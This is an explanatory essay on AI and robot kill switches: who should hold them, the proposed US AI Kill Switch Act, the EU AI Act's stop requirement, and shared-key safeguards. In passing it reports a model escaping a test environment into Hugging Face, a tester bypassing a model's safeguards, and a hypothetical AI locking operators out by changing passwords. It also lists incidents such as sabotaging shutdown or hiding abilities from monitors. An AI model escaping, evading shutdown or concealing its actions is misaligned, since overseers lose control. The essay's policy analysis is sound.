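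The three views disagree most when the contract is clear. Suppose the hospitals' lawyers read a clause allowing a shutdown after 60 days without payment, and accepted it in return for a lower price. On a contractual view, the hospitals have little to complain about. On a rights-based view, the same is true of the hospitals but not of their patients, whose safety the lawyers had no right to trade away. A consequentialist would want to know whether the lower price let the hospitals hire more nurses, and whether anyone expects the company to use the clause.

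A consequentialist may also accept a sacrifice that a rights-based view forbids. If one hospital's unpaid bills were about to bankrupt the company and leave the other 99 without support, stopping that hospital's robots might prevent more harm than it caused. Someone who believes in patients' rights would object that the company shouldn't use that hospital's patients as a means to stay in business.

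The views also disagree about bluffing. Suppose the founder only pretends to have a dead-man switch. A consequentialist should much prefer the bluff to a real switch, because a bluff can't stop a robot by mistake. On White's account, the board has the same complaint either way, because it has to decide as though patients' lives depended on its decision. On a contractual view, the founder has lied about what the company sold. Patients are safer with the bluff than with a real switch, unless the board believes it and keeps a bad founder in charge of their robots.

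## Who should hold the switch?

A contract can limit when a robot company may stop its customers' machines, but it doesn't make the company a good judge of when to stop them. The hospitals or a government agency might judge better, or a shutdown could require several of these parties to agree. Engineers can also build robots that nobody can stop remotely.

### The developer

A developer is usually best placed to understand a defect. When a robot rolls into a wall, the hospital may know only of that one case, but the developer gets the same complaint from twelve hospitals and knows which software version they share. It may also be able to turn off the faulty function without stopping the robots. The developer is responsible for the defect and can do little about it quickly without some remote access.

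But stopping its own product costs the developer money, so Michael Vermeer expects AI companies to avoid using kill switches. Suppose stopping a model for a day costs the developer $10 million and its customers $5 million, and a fault would do $500 million of harm to other people. Counting everyone's losses, the developer should stop the model once the chance of a fault passes 3%. If it expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business, it loses less by keeping the model running until the chance reaches 20%.

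Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, thinks the conflict is smaller than it looks. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), arguing that developers who can shut down their AI agents will win customers from those who can't. This is a good reason to build a switch but a weaker reason to use one, because even customers who value the switch lose their service when the developer uses it.

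The switch also gives the developer leverage over its customers. A developer that can stop a hospital's robots because of a brake fault can usually stop them because of a billing dispute too. The law could let the developer keep the switch but use it only for a defect, which the developer would have to name. The developer would lose little that it deserves to keep, because it has special knowledge of defects but no better claim than anyone else to judge a billing dispute.

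### The owner or operator

People on site know things that the developer can't see remotely, such as whether a particular robot is carrying blood to an operating theatre or is parked in front of a fire door. The owner also bears much of the disruption if a stop proves unnecessary.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure. These systems include software that ranks job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component in some machines. The organisation using the system chooses the overseers, who must have the training and authority to do the job. Article 14 doesn't give anyone outside the organisation a switch, although other parts of the Act let national authorities order a dangerous system off the market.

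Operators can now buy such a control for AI agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from MuleSoft, which is part of the software company Salesforce. An operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. It blocks the credentials the agent needs, so the operator doesn't have to wait for the model's developer to act. MuleSoft says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it, though that presumably depends on the agent having no other credentials.

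The owner of a machine is a poor choice to hold its switch when most of the danger falls on strangers. Waymo left its cars on San Francisco's streets during the blackout until the mayor phoned. Some owners will also disable a control that annoys them, as train drivers did with their dead-man pedals. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a guide for businesses, points out that a remote switch on a local device works only if the user doesn't break the device's software locks.

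An owner may also not know about a defect, but that is easier to fix. The developer can have a duty to warn every owner at once, and an owner who carries on after being warned is plainly to blame for what follows. For AI services, TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* advises chief information officers to consider powers to intervene when they sign contracts with suppliers, without waiting for a law.

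### The government

A developer or owner cannot stop somebody else's machine. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face could defend its own servers, but it had no switch for OpenAI's model. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, argues that a company in this position might need hours or days to reach and persuade the right people. A regulator might also have to stop several companies' models at once.

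The US government has already stopped two models, using a law written for another purpose. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. The department probably relied on export rules that let it impose a licence requirement by letter, without public consultation.

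The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could help build a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could also reveal. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models.

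An outsider can't easily tell who was right, and the letter included no procedure for finding out. Rozenshtein concludes that if the federal government is going to switch models on and off, Congress must set standards and a process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for something similar days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block a model after an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, but with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

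### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would give the government an explicit power of this kind. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer others access to an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing, at market prices, and that earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. A company that spent heavily on training but has hardly any sales would be exempt, as would one that offers its system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

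These companies would have to keep the ability to do four things:

- stop the model from producing answers
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the technology down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through the director of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and could revise the definitions of who and what the law covers once a year. In writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider a series of graduated steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, shutting it down, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. The bill's text only requires the Secretary to consider this framework, although the sponsors say in their press release that the bill establishes it.

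The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the AI of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
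- loss of control, which means the AI pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens in structured testing. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes the trigger as a model causing catastrophic harm, but under the bill's wording a loss of control is enough, even if nobody is hurt.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. Besides carrying it out, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, tell operators and users where practicable how the order affects them, and confirm that it had complied, which the agency would then verify. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the request would not suspend the order. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could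 also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days.

A company that broke the general rules would face a fine of up to $2 million a day, rising to $20 million for defying an emergency order. These are heavy penalties for a company just above the revenue threshold, which takes in about $1.4 million a day from the technology. But a company with sales above $7.3 billion a year takes in more than $20 million a day, so for a while it might find defiance cheaper than stopping. The Attorney General could ask a court to step in, which would probably worry such a company more than the fine. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would also have required companies to be able to shut their AI down quickly. Legal Dive reports that it tied fines to the cost of the computing used to train the model, with a limit of 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

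The U.S. House of Representatives lists the Lieu and Moran bill as H.R. 9917. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) noted in July that Congress had reached no consensus on a federal framework for AI. Lieu said in August that he wanted the bill passed this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). It was still in committee in mid-September. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

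A separate proposal from Moran would give the most advanced developers seven days to report dangerous abilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages*. The AI Kill Switch Act allows 15 days and requires the report to go to Homeland Security. If both passed unchanged, a developer would have to report to two departments by different deadlines during an emergency.

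### What the bill leaves open

In October, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier found it unclear who triggers a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified. The AI Kill Switch Act answers all three questions, but none of its answers is very precise.

Formally, the Secretary of Homeland Security triggers the shutdown. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but doesn't need their agreement, and all three serve the same president. The Secretary also decides whether an incident has occurred and reviews the first appeal.

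Read literally, the bill's duty to keep a shutdown ability covers models that run on customers' own computers. It would require Anthropic to be able to shut down the Pentagon's copy of Claude, as officials feared it already could. The bill doesn't exempt such copies, though the rules might. A company that only posted its weights for download, and ran no service, probably wouldn't meet the definition.

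The order can also target a single user rather than a whole model, which raises the bill's most serious civil-liberties problem. After a covered incident, the Secretary could order a company to suspend a user whom the Secretary had identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or even the company's terms of service. The department would have to argue that the suspension was proportionate to the incident. But the bill lets only the company, not the suspended user, ask for reconsideration or go to the D.C. Circuit. It also exempts nonpublic information that the company gives the department from freedom-of-information requests.

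The definition of a loss of control is so broad that it leaves the third question, when a shutdown is justified, largely to the Secretary. A shopping assistant that keeps recommending the expensive brand when its operator wanted the cheap one is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. Nobody is likely to shut down a model over that, but an official who wanted to punish a company could nearly always find some incident that fits the definition, and the only remaining limit would be the requirement to be "proportionate".

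Yet the definition may have missed one of the two cases the sponsors used to justify the bill. The June dispute was about what people could do with Fable after getting past its safeguards, and the evidence came from a test. On a plain reading, that is neither a loss of control nor any other covered incident, so the Commerce Department might have used its export letter anyway.

Opponents have made blunter objections. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab*, warned that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". That overstates the Secretary's power, because the Secretary has to find that an incident occurred, report to Congress and defend the order if the company challenges it in court. A better objection is that the company's service stays off until the court decides. Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an AI that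 has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A legal order would not stop that AI. The bill requires companies to keep a working means of shutdown, but it doesn't require regular drills, and an untested switch is a poor defence in that scenario.

Supporters can reply that having a power is different from using it. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this point to Canadian members of parliament about a much larger off-switch, one that could halt the development of the most powerful AI. In testimony on openparliament.ca, he said that building one means having the technical, institutional and legal ability to impose restrictions if the political will exists. The distinction is right, but a company may still be slower to criticise an official who can shut it down, even if neither ever mentions the switch.

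### Going to court first

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, as The Next Web explained in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill then before Congress. Anthropic has an obvious interest in requiring court approval, since it had lost two models because of a letter four months earlier, but that experience also gives it a fair argument for the requirement.

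| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's leaked bill | Article 14 of the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can require the stop | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A court, at the government's request | The person overseeing the system |
| What justifies it | An incident that has already occurred | An imminent catastrophic risk | That person's judgement |
| When a judge is involved | Afterwards, if the company asks | Beforehand | Not before the stop |
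| What stops | A model, or some people's access to it | A model | One organisation's use of a system |

Whether a judge should come first depends on how sure the government is and how fast the harm grows. Let *p* be the chance that the model really is dangerous, D the harm it would then do each hour, and S the harm each hour of a needless shutdown. If a judge takes *t* hours to decide, and a mistaken order made without a judge lasts T hours, waiting for the judge is better when

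p·D·t < (1 − p)·S·T.

Suppose the judge takes a day to rule and a mistaken shutdown order lasts a week, the longest the AI Kill Switch Act allows for asking the Secretary to reconsider and getting an answer. If a dangerous model and a needless shutdown do equal harm per hour, the government should wait for the judge unless it is at least 87.5% sure the model is dangerous. That threshold falls to 41% if the dangerous model does ten times as much harm per hour, and to about 6.5% if it does a hundred times as much. An agency that sees an AI attacking the electricity grid should act without waiting for the judge.

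A temporary order would handle both situations better. The Secretary could stop a model at once, but the order would lapse after 24 hours unless a judge extended it. A mistaken shutdown would last a day instead of a week, with no loss of speed in a real emergency. Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act have no end date, and the Act sets no deadline for the court to rule.

### Several parties who must agree

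Another way to restrain a holder is to make it share the switch. Some proposals that seem to do this add holders instead, because they require everyone's permission to run and so give each party a switch. A 2024 proposal summarised on Slashdot would have a regulator periodically renew the licence on an AI chip while the chip's producer administered it. The chip would need both of them to keep running, so either could stop it by doing nothing. A second proposal there would require several parties to sign off on risky AI training before it goes ahead, so any one of them could block it in the same way.

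What limits abuse is a rule that several parties must agree to stop. Suppose there are three, and each has a 2% chance in any year of backing a wrongful stop and a 10% chance of being unreachable, or unwilling to act, in a real emergency. If they behave independently, the results are:

| Who must agree to stop | Chance of a wrongful stop in a year | Chance that a necessary stop fails |
|---|---|---|
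| One holder alone | 2% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 0.12% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.0008% | 27% |

Requiring two of three holders to agree works better than having a single holder on both counts. This depends on the holders being independent, though, and three officials appointed by one president would not be. For the hospitals' robots, the three might be the company's safety engineer, someone the hospitals choose, and a health regulator.

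Even two people take time to reach each other, and a robot rolling toward a patient has to be stopped before then. The three could agree that any one of them may stop the robots for up to an hour, but that a longer stop takes two. The rule would also have to forbid a single holder from repeating the stop, so that a holder acting alone could do at most an hour's harm. Stopping a car on a motorway does most of its harm in the first few minutes, so a single holder should only be able to make the car leave the road and park.

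Sharing control is harder between countries because there is no authority above them. European politicians worry that American companies could shut off digital services in Europe. In an essay summarised by Lawfare, Theodore Christakis pointed out that the European Union's own rules had in effect switched off Microsoft's services to Nayara, an Indian energy company, and called for new international law to prevent such shutoffs. Requiring two of three governments to agree to a shutoff might protect a company like Nayara, but only if at least two of them had no dispute with the company.

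### No remote holder

Hospitals could also buy robots that nobody outside the building can stop. Thieves would have no shutdown key to steal, no official could be pressured into using one, and the robots would not depend on a founder's account staying active. Anyone nearby could still stop a robot by pressing a red button on it.

This arrangement has an obvious weakness when a defect affects every machine. If the company found a brake fault in all 5,000 robots, it could phone the 100 hospitals and have staff at each press 50 buttons. That might take an hour or two, compared with 25 days for ten technicians who could each visit 20 robots a day. It would be slower than a stop command, but tolerable for a fault that makes some robots dangerous some of the time.

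This works because hospitals are full of people who can reach the robots and know whom to call. It wouldn't work for driverless cars, or for stolen chips in a building whose occupants want to keep them running. It isn't possible for a model on its developer's servers, because whoever runs the servers can turn them off.

If a manufacturer can send software to a machine, as Yutong could with Ruter's bus, it can probably disable the machine remotely, even if the machine was built without a remote stop. To prevent this, the owner has to control the update link as well. The machine could have a physical switch that connects it for maintenance and otherwise leaves it offline, but it would then get urgent security fixes late.

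### Dividing the power

Some person or organization will still hold a remote switch for most machines, so the practical task is to limit what that holder can do alone. The available safeguards prevent different abuses, and some take much more time than others.

| Safeguard | Abuse it prevents | Delay it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rights to stop and to restart | Selling the restart for money or concessions | None before the stop; hours or days before the restart |
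| Several keys | One employee or intruder stopping a whole fleet | Minutes, or longer at night |
| Written triggers | Making up a reason afterwards | None for a listed danger; possibly hours of argument for an unlisted one |
| Notice | Using surprise as pressure | The whole notice period |
| Logs that the holder can't edit | Passing off a deliberate stop as a fault | None |
| Quick review | Winning a dispute by outlasting the other side | None if the review follows the stop |
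| Compensation | Stopping carelessly because other people pay | None directly, though the holder may hesitate |
| Handover after bankruptcy | A creditor or buyer acquiring the switch as leverage | None if a successor is ready |

Separating the right to stop a machine from the right to restart it is probably the most effective way to prevent leverage, because a holder who can't restart the machine can't demand payment for doing so. In the earlier example, keeping most of the robots idle cost the hospitals $588,000 a day. If the hospitals' own engineers could restart them within two hours, the shutdown would cost about $49,000, and the company could hardly use that to collect $7.5 million. The company would also need to show new evidence before stopping the same robots again.

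Letting the owner restart the machines is risky because a hospital that is short of porters may be tempted to put robots with bad brakes back in the corridors. When the stop was for a safety defect, an independent inspector should clear the machines before they go back into use, even though that could take a day or two.

Advance notice is appropriate when a machine is being stopped over a debt or an expired contract, because nobody is in immediate danger. A robot with failed brakes should be stopped without it, and if every stop required notice, someone would eventually be injured. A written list of triggers can specify which stops require notice. The list should include an entry for unforeseen dangers, perhaps one that permits only a short stop.

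A review of a shutdown has to finish before the people affected give in. For the driver with the blocked car battery, even a fair ruling after three weeks would have come too late. A company that loses the use of a model starts losing customers much sooner than that. The reviewer also shouldn't be the person who ordered the shutdown, but under the AI Kill Switch Act the Secretary would do both.

Compensation is harder to get right, because a holder afraid of paying may leave a dangerous machine running. It would be fairer to make a private holder pay only if the evidence at the time didn't meet a written trigger. If the evidence did meet it, the holder would owe nothing, even if the alarm later proved false. A government could compensate users and companies from a public fund, which the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't provide. Officials would then have less reason to hesitate but also no financial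 reason to be careful, so the review would have to restrain them.

Companies need to prepare for bankruptcy because machines that depend on regular permission can stop before a court acts. If a judge took a month to put someone in charge of the company, the AI chip with 11.6 days of permission would stop long before then. To prevent that, the company can deposit its software and a working signing key with an escrow agent, an independent firm that holds them for the customers and can start renewing permissions on the day the company fails. The agent should practise this once a year on a few parked machines. It should have no right to sell the key, because otherwise the creditors could auction control of 5,000 hospital robots to whoever expected to profit most from it.
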